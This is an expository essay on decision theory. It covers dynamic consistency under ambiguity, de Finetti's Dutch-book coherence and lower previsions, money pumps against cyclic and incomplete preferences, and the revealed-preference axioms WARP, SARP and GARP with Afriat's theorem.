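A set of distributions is *rectangular* for a given order of news if, at each step, combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with another member's probabilities for what follows always gives a distribution in the set. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that values plans by the worst distribution in its set is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

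The set in the urn example isn't rectangular. One distribution in the set gives a 3/4 chance that the ball isn't yellow, and another gives black a probability of 4/7 if the ball isn't yellow. Combining them gives black an overall probability of 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7, but every distribution in the set gives black 1/3.

We can make the set rectangular by adding all such combinations. When yellow also pays, the bet on black is still worth 7/12, but the bet on red falls from 2/3 to 4/7. The agent now prefers black from the start, so it no longer reverses its preference. However, it has lost the preference that made it avoid ambiguity. Its set also includes distributions in which black has a probability other than 1/3, although the agent knows that exactly 40 of the 120 balls are black.

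Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be too strong a requirement in this case. They also distinguish the set of probabilities an agent thinks possible from the set that represents its preferences, because the second set reflects how the agent reasons backwards from later choices. On this view, the extra distributions in the second set aren't mistaken beliefs about the urn, but the agent still has to give up a bet that many people find reasonable.

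In other cases a rectangular set is natural. Suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the agent thinks the chance of going up is between 40 and 60 per cent, whatever has happened before. Its set can include every way of choosing a probability in that range at each step, so it already contains any combination of its members. If the agent instead thought the chance was fixed but unknown, the set would contain only distributions with the same chance at every step and would not be rectangular.

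The order of information matters too. Suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is black. In the original urn set, black always has probability 1/3, and if the ball isn't black, red has a probability between 3/8 and 5/8. The set contains every combination of these probabilities, so it is rectangular for this order. The agent that reversed its bet after learning about yellow will therefore be consistent here for any bets we offer it.

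In 1993 Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton had imposed a stronger requirement, dynamic consistency whichever event the agent might learn about. They found that an agent that meets this requirement and satisfies Savage's axioms other than the sure-thing principle must have Bayesian beliefs. A single probability distribution represents those beliefs, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule.

The urn example shows why the wider requirement is so demanding. If all three colours are possible, no set with more than one distribution is rectangular both when the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow and when it first learns whether the ball is black. An agent with a single distribution ranks red and black the same way whether or not yellow also pays. An observer who reveals information in only one order might therefore see no reversals even if the agent's beliefs aren't Bayesian.

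## When can prices or trades produce a sure loss?

An agent whose beliefs form a single probability distribution also passes an older test, based on the prices it quotes for bets. A *unit ticket* on an event pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose an agent names a price for a ticket on each of several events, and must buy or sell as many tickets at those prices as a customer wants. In *La prévision*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937) called such prices coherent if no combination of these trades gives the agent a sure loss.

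### De Finetti's criterion

We can describe each possible world by a list with a 1 for every event that happens in it and a 0 for every event that doesn't. This list is the world's *truth-value vector*. Bonzio, Flaminio and Galeazzi, in *Sure-wins under coherence*, state de Finetti's criterion in geometric form:

Prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth-value vectors of the possible worlds, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

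Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and the agent quotes 0.4 for a ticket on each. The truth-value vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The entries of each vector add up to 1, so the entries of any weighted average do too. The agent's prices add up to 1.2, so they are not a weighted average of these vectors. A customer can sell the agent one ticket on each candidate for $1.20 in total. Only one ticket pays $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whoever wins.

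If each ticket's price is a weighted average of its payouts over the possible worlds, with the same weights for every ticket, no combination of tickets can produce a sure loss. Each ticket's average profit under those weights is zero, because its price equals its average payout. The average profit of any combination is therefore also zero, so the agent can't lose money in every world.

If the prices aren't a weighted average, we can construct the loss by a method that *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits to de Finetti. The weighted averages form a solid shape with truth-value vectors at its corners. Let p be the list of prices and c the point of the shape nearest to p. The customer makes the agent buy p₁ − c₁ tickets on the first event, p₂ − c₂ on the second, and so on, where a negative number means that the agent sells. In a world with truth-value vector w, the agent's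 profit is

(p − c)·(w − p) = (p − c)·(w − c) − |p − c|²,

where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. The first term on the right can't be positive. If it were, we could get closer to p by moving from c towards w, but c is already the nearest point. The agent therefore loses at least |p − c|² in every world. In the election, c is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the agent buys one fifteenth of a ticket on each candidate and loses 1/75 of a dollar. With whole tickets, the loss is 15 times as large, or 20 cents.

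Coherent prices don't always protect an agent from a set of bets that it might lose but can't win, although the essay also claims that they do. An agent that quotes 0 for an event that could happen will give away tickets on it. The agent can't gain from this, and it loses money only if the event happens, so the loss isn't sure and its prices are still coherent.

### When any prices will do

Events are *logically independent* if every combination of them happening and not happening is possible. Prices between 0 and 1 on such events can't produce a sure loss. Whatever tickets the agent buys and sells, there is a possible world in which every ticket it bought pays and every ticket it sold doesn't, and the agent can't lose money in that world.

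For example, suppose an agent quotes 0.99 for heads on each of 50 tosses of a fair coin. A customer who sells it one ticket on each toss collects $49.50 and can expect to pay out $25. The agent profits only if all 50 tosses land heads, a chance of about one in a quadrillion. Its prices still don't produce a sure loss, because that outcome is possible.

An agent can fail the test only if the events are logically related. Bonzio and colleagues give the example of a horse race with two Italian horses, one of which is horse number 1. If horse 1 wins, an Italian horse wins, so the possible truth-value vectors for "horse 1 wins" and "an Italian horse wins" are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their weighted averages form the triangle of price pairs in which the second price is at least as high as the first. If we choose both prices at random between 0 and 1, the pair has a 50% chance of passing.

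Now take two logically independent events, A and B, and add a ticket on "A and B". Write a, b and c for the three prices. The possible worlds are that both events happen, only A happens, only B happens, or neither does. The prices force us to give these worlds the weights

c, a − c, b − c and 1 − a − b + c.

The prices pass exactly when none of these weights is negative, so c must be at most the smaller of a and b and at least the larger of a + b − 1 and 0. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, c must be between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent quotes 0.2, a customer can sell it one ticket on A and one on B for a total of $1.30, and buy a ticket on "A and B" for $0.20. The agent pays a net $1.10 and gets back at most $1.

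We can now calculate how often random prices pass. For given a and b, the chance that a random c passes is the length of the interval between its bounds:

- The upper bound is the smaller of a and b. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is ⅓ on average.
- The lower bound is a + b − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. This equals a minus the smaller of a and 1 − b, so its average is ½ − ⅓ = ⅙.

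The average length is ⅓ − ⅙ = ⅙, so one sixth of random price triples pass. This calculation uses a special case of de Finetti's theorem that if an agent has coherent prices for some events, the coherent prices for any further event form an interval (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011, *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*).

Avoiding a sure loss is much harder in the election example, because the three prices must add up to exactly 1. If we choose the prices at random from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero. If we allow only whole cents, 5,151 of the 1,030,301 possible triples add up to 1, or about 0.5 per cent.

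A sure-loss test can also be too demanding. Suppose an agent quotes 0.5 for a ticket that pays if a particular digit of π, which nobody has calculated, is even. The digit is even in every possible world or in none, so one side of the bet is certain to lose, although nobody knows which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that an intermediate degree of belief can still be more reasonable in cases like this.

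### Prices from different people and different days

Two lists of prices can each be coherent but allow a sure loss when combined. In another example from Bonzio and colleagues, one bookmaker quotes ½ each for heads and tails, while another quotes ⅓ for heads and ⅔ for tails. A customer who buys tails from the first and heads from the second pays 5/6 of a dollar and is certain to collect $1. Bonzio and colleagues prove that if exactly one of the priced events must happen, any two different coherent lists of prices allow a sure win of this kind.

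The customer can use only one bookmaker for each event. Without that limit, any difference in price would allow a sure loss for the two bookmakers combined, since a customer could buy a ticket from the cheaper one and sell the same ticket to the other. Neither bookmaker has made a mistake individually, so there is a fault only if we treat the two as a single agent. That could make sense for two branches of the same firm, which would have reason to compare their prices.

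The same problem can arise when one agent quotes prices on two days. Suppose an agent quotes 0.6 today for a ticket on rain on Saturday, and plans to quote either 0.3 or 0.5 tomorrow after seeing the forecast. A customer can sell the agent a ticket today and buy it back tomorrow, and the agent will lose at least 10 cents. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* shows that the agent avoids this only if today's prices are a weighted average of the prices it plans to quote tomorrow. The proof uses the same geometry, with planned prices in place of possible worlds.

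All these losses also require a customer who wants to cause them. An agent with incoherent prices might never meet one, or might refuse to bet. Following Alan Hájek, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a customer who took the opposite side of every bet would give the agent a sure gain. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, avoid these questions by restating de Finetti's principle as a condition on one person's preferences, with no bookmaker or sequence of moves. This seems the better way to read the criterion, because the prices in the election conflict with each other whether or not anyone profits from them.

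### When the agent only has to buy

De Finetti's agent must be willing to both buy and sell a bet at a single price. The statistician Cedric Smith dropped this requirement in 1961, and Peter Walley developed the idea into a general theory in 1991. In Walley's theory, the *lower prevision* of a bet is the highest price the agent would pay for it, and the *upper prevision* is the lowest price at which it would sell. Between the two prices, the agent can decline to trade. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) explains that the agent's buying prices incur a sure loss if some combination of acceptable purchases loses money whatever happens.

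Suppose an agent will pay up to x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, and up to y dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If x + y is more than 1, a customer can sell the agent both tickets for more than the $1 they will pay out, so the agent is sure to lose money. If x + y is at most 1, no combination of purchases produces a sure loss. Each pair of opposite tickets costs at most $1 and pays $1. If the agent buys extra tickets of one kind, each costs at most $1 and pays $1 if that kind wins, so the agent doesn't lose money in that outcome. If x and y are drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, the agent avoids a sure loss half the time. If the agent also had to sell at these prices, x + y would have to be exactly 1 to avoid a sure loss.

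| Events with prices | Pass if the agent buys and sells | Pass if it only buys |
|---|---|---|
| Two logically independent events | 100% | 100% |
| "Horse 1 wins"; "an Italian horse wins" | 50% | 100% |
| A; B; "A and B" | 17% | 100% |
| An event and its negation | 0% | 50% |
| Three candidates, one of whom must win | 0% | 17% |

The second and third rows reach 100 per cent because all the tickets can pay at once. An agent that only buys doesn't lose when they all do, so its prices can never produce a sure loss. It might therefore pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on horse 1 but only 30 cents for a ticket on any Italian horse, though the Italian ticket pays whenever the horse 1 ticket does. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* calls avoiding sure loss too weak a condition for such reasons. Walley's stronger condition, which he also calls coherence, lets the customer add one bet in the opposite direction.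 The customer could then sell the agent the horse 1 ticket for 50 cents and buy the Italian ticket from it for 30, and the agent would lose at least 20 cents.

Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, apply the distinction to people who make decisions for others. A fund manager values each of two complementary bets on the long-run effects of global warming at 0.4. No single probability justifies both values, because they add up to 0.8 rather than 1. But she can justify them by saying that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and that she values each bet by its worst case. A sceptic who could make her sell both bets would cause her a sure loss. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that worst-case values of this kind are exactly those that survive a sceptic who can take at most one bet in the opposite direction.

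De Finetti and Savage objected in 1962 that agents with separate buying and selling prices would do worse than agents with a single price. Vicig and Seidenfeld retell De Finetti and Savage's example with 200 tickets. Half pay €100 if an event happens and half pay €100 if it doesn't, and the tickets in each half cost €1, €2 and so on up to €100. An agent with a single price of 0.63 buys 63 tickets on the event and 37 against it. An agent that buys at 0.53 and sells at 0.73 buys 53 on the event and 27 against it. The second agent ends up with €90 less whether or not the event happens.

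The second agent makes money either way, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss. But its strategy is dominated, because it would have made more money either way by buying what the first agent bought. Vicig and Seidenfeld reject this account of how such an agent would choose, calling it myopic because it has the agent consider each ticket alone. The ten extra tickets on the event cost €585 and the ten extra on its negation cost €325. Together they cost €910 and always pay €1,000, so an agent that considered them as a package would buy them.

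### Money pumps

An agent can also lose through trades in goods, as the pizza eater with circular tastes did. Suppose it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and would pay one coin to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with a coffee and ten coins.

| Offer, at one coin each | Drink after the trade | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee for tea | Tea | 9 |
| Tea for cocoa | Cocoa | 8 |
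| Cocoa for coffee | Coffee | 7 |

The agent has the same drink as before and three fewer coins. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because the trader can repeat the offers until the coins run out.

Suppose the last offer is cocoa for juice instead of cocoa for coffee. However many offers the agent accepts, we can explain its trades if we suppose that each new drink was worth at least two coins more to it than the last, and that any drink it refused was worth no more than the one it kept. It can't have overpaid, because the only way to get juice is to make all three trades. The same is true of any chain of offers that exchanges one good for the next and never returns to a good the agent has already held. The agent might prefer coffee to cocoa, but it never has to choose between them.

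The loss can reappear if the trader will take any drink in exchange, because different sequences of trades can then lead to the same drink at different prices. An agent that trades coffee for tea and then tea for cocoa pays two coins for a cocoa it could have had for one.

Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study choices of this kind, in which an agent has a starting option and must end with something at least as good. They exclude ties between different options, for the same reason that the weak criterion excludes constant utility functions. Without ties, no acyclic preference fits a cycle of three swaps. They also prove that if an agent's choices fit some acyclic preference, they fit a complete ranking of all the options. The test doesn't depend on what the agent refuses, so an agent that never trades passes automatically.

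### An agent that sees the offers coming

Critics of money pumps object that an agent would not make all of these trades if it knew about them in advance. Suppose the agent with the coffee knows all three offers. It can see that if it trades the tea for cocoa, it will then pay another coin to get its coffee back, which would leave it with coffee and seven coins. If it keeps the tea, it will have tea and nine coins. It therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second. The pump fails because the agent has paid only one coin, for a drink it prefers to coffee.

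The philosopher Johan Gustafsson replies to this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a pump that works on an agent with foresight. We can build one with the same three drinks. The agent starts with a tea, and the trader announces these offers:

1. Pay one coin now, keep the tea, and hear no more offers.
2. Otherwise, swap the tea for a coffee, free of charge.
3. If you refuse that too, swap the tea for a cocoa, free of charge.

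The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, it would take the cocoa, because it prefers cocoa to tea. At the second, refusing would leave it with cocoa in the end, so it would take the coffee, which it prefers. At the first, it can pay a coin to keep the tea or end up with coffee. It prefers tea to coffee by more than a coin, so it pays. But if it had refused all three offers, it would have kept both the tea and the coin.

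This answers the foresight objection, since the agent's own predictions lead it to pay. The agent also pays at the first step, so the argument doesn't depend on how it would reason after making a mistake. But the argument assumes the agent will take the cocoa if it gets to the third offer. McClennen's resolute chooser could plan to refuse every offer and then do so. An agent that can't stick to such a plan, or thinks that only the remaining options should matter, must give up its circular preferences to avoid paying.

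### The dispute over coherence theorems

Avoiding circular preferences is still a long way from maximising expected utility. Elliott Thornley, who writes as EJT, and Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that no theorem about dominated strategies closes the gap. They go through the theorems that people usually cite:

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey derive expected utility from axioms about preferences and don't mention dominated strategies.
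- Dutch book theorems and Cox's theorem restrict only degrees of belief.
- The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It says that a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

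Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can have a violin or a boat and prefers neither. If it is indifferent, adding one coin to the violin will make it prefer the violin. If it still prefers neither after the coin is added, it has a *preferential gap* between the two, and its preferences are incomplete. No utility function represents these preferences, because the violin and the boat would need equal utility, and adding the coin would break the tie.

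Gustafsson gives a money pump against such preferences, one that Ruth Chang had suggested in 1997. The agent starts with the violin and can trade it for the boat, then trade the boat for the violin minus one coin. Its preferences permit both trades because it has a preferential gap between the two options in each. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the violin it started with and one coin fewer.

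Thornley and Hendrycks reply that the agent's preferences don't force it to make either trade. If it follows their rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, it can trade the violin for the boat, then keep the boat when offered the violin less a coin. They also argue that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own choices. The rule could do so only if the agent liked every remaining option less than one it had turned down, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned that option down.

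Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, as he says himself. If an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences, those arguments don't apply to it.

Rohin Shah objected that the claim "there are no coherence theorems" depends on an odd definition of a coherence theorem, and he offered a simple theorem of his own. Suppose an agent assigns to every pair of situations an amount it would pay to move from the first to the second, and no circular route makes it pay a positive total. If it would pay to move from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, it must then demand payment to move from 3 to 1, or the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Shah acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, because the agent has an amount for every pair.

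By the end of the exchange, they agreed on the mathematics. Shah thought that an English summary of a theorem needn't list every assumption, and that he had already made the main criticism when he wrote that coherence arguments don't show that an agent must have preferences at all. But the completeness assumption matters here, because anyone who wants to conclude that an agent maximises expected utility has to argue separately that its preferences are complete.

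### Would an agent keep its gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell offered such an argument in 2023. They suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences has reason to commit itself to choices that make its preferences complete. Imagine a firm with two partners that accepts a deal only if neither partner loses money. A coin toss will decide which of two deals the firm is offered. One costs the first partner $1 and earns the second $3, and the other does the reverse. The firm would refuse either deal, so both partners would get nothing. If they agree before the toss to accept whichever deal comes, each gains $1 on average. The firm then acts as if it were maximising the partners' total income.

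The argument has force when an agent expects many chances of this kind and can bind itself in advance. It has less force when the agent faces a single choice, or when no combination of choices is better by all of its standards. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences and argues that agents who follow it avoid dominated strategies. The paper also considers whether such a rule would gradually remove the gaps in their preferences, an effect Petersen calls *trammelling*, and argues that gaps can remain.

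An agent that keeps gaps in its preferences can fail one coherence criterion and pass another. Suppose we offer the agent with the violin three separate choices, each with no history. It chooses the boat over the violin, the violin minus a coin over the boat, and the violin over the violin minus a coin. These choices form a cycle in the revealed-preference graph, so the agent fails both the weak and the strict criterion. But a trader who tries to exploit the cycle will earn nothing, because once the agent has traded its violin for the boat, it refuses to trade the boat for the violin minus a coin.

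## Which sets of comparisons can reveal inconsistent preferences?

The agent with the violin answered three questions, and its choices formed a cycle. If we had left out any one of them, its other two answers would have looked consistent. So whether an inconsistency can appear depends on which comparisons an observer offers.

We can draw a set of pairwise questions as a *comparison graph*, where each option is a point and a line joins two options if we ask the agent to choose between them. A strict answer turns the line into an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one. As with the strict criterion, the answers fit a ranking exactly when the arrows contain no directed cycle.

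If we draw options as points and comparisons as lines, preferences can form a directed cycle only where the lines form a closed loop. If the graph has no loop, every pattern of strict answers fits some ranking. To build that ranking, start at any option and follow the lines outwards, giving each new option a utility one higher than the option we came from if the agent prefers the new one, and one lower if it doesn't. We reach each option by only one route, so we never have to give it two different utilities. An agent therefore cannot contradict itself when answering 99 questions that link 100 options in a chain, but it can when answering three questions that compare three options with each other.

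### Counting the patterns that pass

Stanley (1973), in *Acyclic orientations of graphs*, gives a formula for the number of patterns without a directed cycle. It uses the graph's *chromatic polynomial*, χ(k), which is the number of ways to colour the points with k colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For a triangle, there are k colours for one point, k − 1 for the next and k − 2 for the last, so χ(k) = k(k − 1)(k − 2). Stanley proves that a graph with p points has

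(−1)ᵖ χ(−1)

patterns without a cycle. For the triangle, χ(−1) = (−1)(−2)(−3) = −6, and the sign in front turns this into 6.

These numbers come from a step in the proof. Suppose we remove the question about A and B, and the remaining answers contain no cycle. When we put the question back, at least one of its two possible answers creates no cycle. Otherwise there would already be a chain of arrows from A to B and another from B to A, which together form a cycle. Neither answer creates a cycle when no chain connects A and B in either direction, and there are as many such patterns as there are passing patterns for the smaller graph that treats A and B as a single option. The number of passing patterns is therefore the number without the question plus the number with A and B merged. For example, removing one line from a square leaves a chain of three questions, which has 8 passing patterns.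 Merging the ends of that chain gives a triangle, which has 6, so the square has 14.

| Pairs in the questions | Possible patterns | Fit a ranking | Chance pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tree on five options | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Triangle | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Square | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Square with one diagonal | 32 | 18 | 56% |
| All pairs among four options | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| All pairs among five options | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |

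The square has one more question than the triangle but is easier to pass, because a single loop of any length has only two failing patterns, those in which the arrows run all the way round in one direction or the other. If ten questions form a loop through ten options, 1,022 of the 1,024 possible patterns pass. If ten questions cover every pair among five options, only 120 pass, because when we ask about every pair, exactly one passing pattern corresponds to each possible ranking.

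These figures are for the strict criterion. The weak criterion fails only if we can follow arrows from every option to every other, so 40 of the 64 patterns for four options pass it, as do 480 of the 1,024 patterns for five. If any option appears in only one question, every pattern passes the weak criterion, because that option can't be part of a cycle.

### Nested and crossing budgets

Economists usually observe shoppers who choose among many baskets of goods at once. A shopper reveals a preference for the basket she buys over every other basket she could have afforded.

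Suppose she spends $12 a week on apples and bread, and can buy fractions of each. In a cheap week both cost $1, and in an expensive week apples cost $3 and bread costs $2. Any basket she can afford in the expensive week would cost at most $6 in the cheap week. But any basket that uses up her $12 in the cheap week contains 12 items, which would cost at least $24 in the expensive week. The budgets are *nested*, meaning that one lies inside the other. Her choices can therefore reveal a preference for the cheap week's basket over the expensive week's, but not the reverse. In a longer series of nested budgets, all the arrows run from larger budgets to smaller ones, so they can't form a cycle.

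Now suppose apples cost $1 and bread $2 in week A, and the prices are swapped in week B. She can afford more apples in week A and more bread in week B, so the budgets *cross*. Only the basket of 4 apples and 4 loaves costs exactly $12 in both weeks.

| Basket | Cost in week A | Cost in week B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 5 loaves | $12 | $9 |
| 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 | $12 |
| 8 apples, 2 loaves | $12 | $18 |
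| 2 apples, 8 loaves | $18 | $12 |

If she buys 2 apples and 5 loaves in week A, then 5 apples and 2 loaves in week B, her choices are inconsistent, because each week she could have bought the other week's basket and kept $3. If she instead buys 8 apples and 2 loaves in week A, then 2 apples and 8 loaves in week B, her purchases reveal no preference between the two baskets, because she could not have afforded either one in the other week.

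Crossing budgets make a violation possible but not necessarily likely. She contradicts herself only if she buys at most 4 of the 12 apples she could afford in week A and at most 4 of the 12 loaves she could afford in week B. If she picks a point on each budget line at random, each of these has a probability of one third, so she passes 8 times out of 9.

Household surveys often come close to the nested case, because incomes change more than relative prices do. In *Cardinal Revealed Preference, Price-Dependent Utility, and Consistent Binary Choice*, Aguiar and Serrano (2018) attribute the high pass rates in these surveys to limited price variation. They report much lower pass rates in experiments and supermarket scanner data, where prices vary substantially.

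### The axioms of revealed preference

Economists use several axioms to test lists of purchases:

- The *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP) forbids a direct reversal, in which each of two different baskets is revealed preferred to the other.
- The *strong axiom* (SARP) also forbids longer cycles of different baskets.
- The *generalised axiom* (GARP) forbids a cycle only if the shopper could have saved money on at least one step by buying the next basket in the cycle.

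GARP is more lenient than SARP because it allows ties. If every basket in a cycle cost exactly what the shopper spent, she might be indifferent among them. But if one was cheaper, she could have bought it and spent the difference on a little more of everything, so indifference can't explain the cycle.

This reasoning assumes that the shopper prefers more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without some such assumption, a constant utility function explains any list of purchases. The reasoning also assumes that utility doesn't depend on prices. Aguiar and Serrano cite results from the 1970s showing that an unrestricted *price-dependent* utility function can explain any purchases. Similarly, a utility function that depends on the route can explain any robot's behavior.

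In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed exactly what GARP implies. For any finite list of purchases, these statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. Some preference ranking explains them, and under that ranking every basket has a better one arbitrarily close to it.
3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains them.

A utility function is *concave* if the utility of an average of two baskets is at least the average of their utilities. Economists often assume that preferences can be represented by a continuous, concave utility function, but by Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases can refute this assumption only if it violates GARP.

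The proof constructs the utility function. It assigns a number uₜ and a positive weight λₜ to each purchase t, then defines the utility of any basket x as

U(x) is the lowest value, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ(cost of x at the prices in t − amount spent in t).

If the purchases satisfy GARP, we can choose these numbers so that the basket bought in t has utility uₜ. For any other basket the shopper could have afforded at the time, the bracket is zero or negative, so that basket's utility is at most uₜ.

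For the shopper who buys 8 apples and 2 loaves in week A, then 2 apples and 8 loaves in week B, we can set both numbers u to 0 and both weights to 1. The utility of a basket is then its cost at week A's prices or at week B's, whichever is smaller, minus 12. Both her baskets have a utility of 0, and no basket she could have afforded in either week has a higher utility.

Similarly, purchases satisfy SARP exactly when some utility function of this kind makes each purchased basket better than every other available basket. This is the strict criterion applied to purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues credit the theorem to later work by Matzkin and Richter and by Lee and Wong.

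A sensible shopper can fail GARP when goods come only in whole units. Suppose she has $3 each time she shops. She buys a pen for $3 when a notebook costs $2, then buys a notebook for $3 when a pen costs $2. These choices violate GARP because each time she passed up the cheaper item. But if she only wants as many items as possible, she has made no mistake, because she could afford only one each time. The violation arises because the description of her choices leaves out part of the menu. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that GARP applies again if she could have spent the dollar saved by buying the cheaper item on some divisible good that she values.

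### Why transitivity adds nothing with two goods

In 1958 the economist Hugh Rose proved that when there are only two goods, any purchases that violate SARP also violate WARP, so SARP's ban on longer cycles rules out no additional purchases.

To see why, we divide each week's prices by the amount the shopper spent that week. Each *normalised price* is the fraction of that week's budget that one unit of the good costs, so she can afford a basket if its total cost at these prices is at most 1. A *mix* of two price lists is a weighted average of them, and a basket's cost at the mix is the same weighted average of its costs at the two lists.

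Among any three weeks, if one week's price list is at least as high as another's for both goods, their budgets are nested or identical. Otherwise, of any two lists, the one with the higher apple price has the lower bread price. If week 1 is the week with the middle apple price, some mix of the other two lists has the same apple price as week 1. Only the bread price can differ, so week 1's prices are either no higher than the mix's for both goods or no lower for both.

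Suppose the three purchases form a cycle, with basket 1 revealed preferred to basket 2, basket 2 to basket 3, and basket 3 to basket 1.

- If week 1's prices are no higher than the mix, basket 3 was affordable in week 1. It was affordable in both weeks 2 and 3, so it is affordable at any mix of their prices. Basket 1 is therefore revealed preferred to basket 3, which is a direct reversal.
- If week 1's prices are no lower than the mix, suppose there is no direct reversal. Basket 2 must then have been too expensive in week 3. It cost the whole budget in week 2, so it costs more than the budget at a mix of the two lists, and therefore also in week 1. But then basket 1 could not be revealed preferred to basket 2.

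The reverse cycle fails for the same reason, as do the cases with nested budgets. A similar argument rules out longer cycles without direct reversals.

With a single good, even WARP can't be violated, because a larger amount always costs more. *Transitive preferences in multi-member households* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2014) extends this result to households whose members divide their purchases efficiently. If an observer sees only a couple's total purchases of apples and bread, she can always suppose that one partner eats all the apples and the other all the bread, in which case neither can be inconsistent. In general, a household with L members can't be shown to be inconsistent if there are at most L goods. A couple can fail with three goods, and the paper constructs four purchases that satisfy the couple's version of WARP but not its version of SARP.

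### When three goods make a difference

A single shopper can also form a cycle without a direct reversal if there are three goods. Suppose she again spends $12 a week.

| Week | Apples | Bread | Cheese | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | 6 apples |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | 6 loaves |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | 6 cheeses |

In week 1 she could have bought the loaves for $6, but the cheeses would have cost $18. In week 2 she could have afforded the cheeses but not the apples, and in week 3 the apples but not the loaves. She therefore reveals a preference for apples over bread, bread over cheese, and cheese over apples. Her purchases satisfy WARP but violate both SARP and GARP.

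The argument for two goods fails here because no week's prices are consistently above or below a mix of the others. Any mix of the lists for weeks 2 and 3 puts bread between $2 and $3 and cheese between $1 and $2. In week 1, bread is cheaper than its range and cheese is more expensive. The same is true of the other weeks, with the goods in different roles.

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2018), in *Transitivity of preferences*, prove exactly which sets of prices allow purchases to satisfy WARP but violate SARP. They call a set of normalised price lists a *triangular configuration* if, among any three lists, at least one is no higher than some weighted average of the other two for every good, or no lower for every good. If the prices meet this condition, any purchases that violate SARP also violate WARP. If any three lists fail it, some purchases at those prices satisfy WARP but violate SARP.

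An observer can check this condition from prices and spending before knowing what anyone bought. Cherchye and colleagues show that adding a single price list to a set that meets the condition can create a cycle through every purchase, with no shorter cycle. Checking only for short cycles can therefore miss an inconsistency.

The condition has been applied to two sets of household data. The Spanish data cover 1,585 households, with eight observations of 15 non-durable goods for each. For 69.34 per cent of the households, the prices meet the condition, so passing SARP is no more evidence of transitive preferences than passing WARP. For the rest, requiring transitivity could change the result of the test.

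An older justification for testing only WARP is that the goods can be divided into two groups, with prices within each group always moving in proportion. None of the Spanish households meets the corresponding condition, so the test on triples is much more useful in practice.

The British data cover food, other non-durables and services in each year from 1975 to 1999, with spending set at the average income for the year. Of the 2,300 possible triples of years, about 55 (2.39 per cent) violate the condition. This is a small share, as Cherchye and colleagues say, but it is enough for some possible purchases to violate SARP without violating WARP.

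These figures concern only whether SARP can catch something that WARP misses. Nested budgets also meet the condition, and then neither axiom can fail.

### Treating states as menus

The same reasoning applies to policies if we treat each state as a menu of the outcomes the agent can still reach. The outcome where the policy ends is the choice from that menu. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that, for any collection of menus, the chosen options are exactly the best ones under some ranking if and only if the choices satisfy his *congruence axiom*. The axiom forbids any cycle in which each option is chosen when the next is available, and at least once the next option is not also an acceptable choice. When the agent chooses a single outcome from each menu, the axiom is equivalent to the strict criterion.

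If no two menus share more than one outcome, an agent's preferences can be inconsistent only through a cycle across three or more menus. Suppose we place a robot in one of three rooms. The first has doors to docks X and Y, the second to Y and Z, and the third to Z and X. No two rooms share both docks, but 2 of the 8 possible policies are still inconsistent. One chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and the other makes the opposite choice in each room.

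If we add a hall with a door to each room, the robot can reach all three docks from the hall, and there are now 24 policies. There are 6 consistent ways to choose in the rooms. In each of them, the robot reaches its favourite dock from two rooms, so two choices in the hall fit the same ranking. The strict criterion therefore passes 12 of the 24 policies.

The hall also turns every cycle into a direct reversal. If the robot's choices in the rooms are circular, then whichever dock it goes to from the hall, there is a room where it rejects that dock for another one it could have reached from the hall. *How Strong Is The Weak Axiom?* (Caradonna, 2018) characterises the collections of menus for which WARP alone is enough to rule out cycles. The condition holds for very small and very large collections but can fail for those in between, as it does for the three rooms without the hall.

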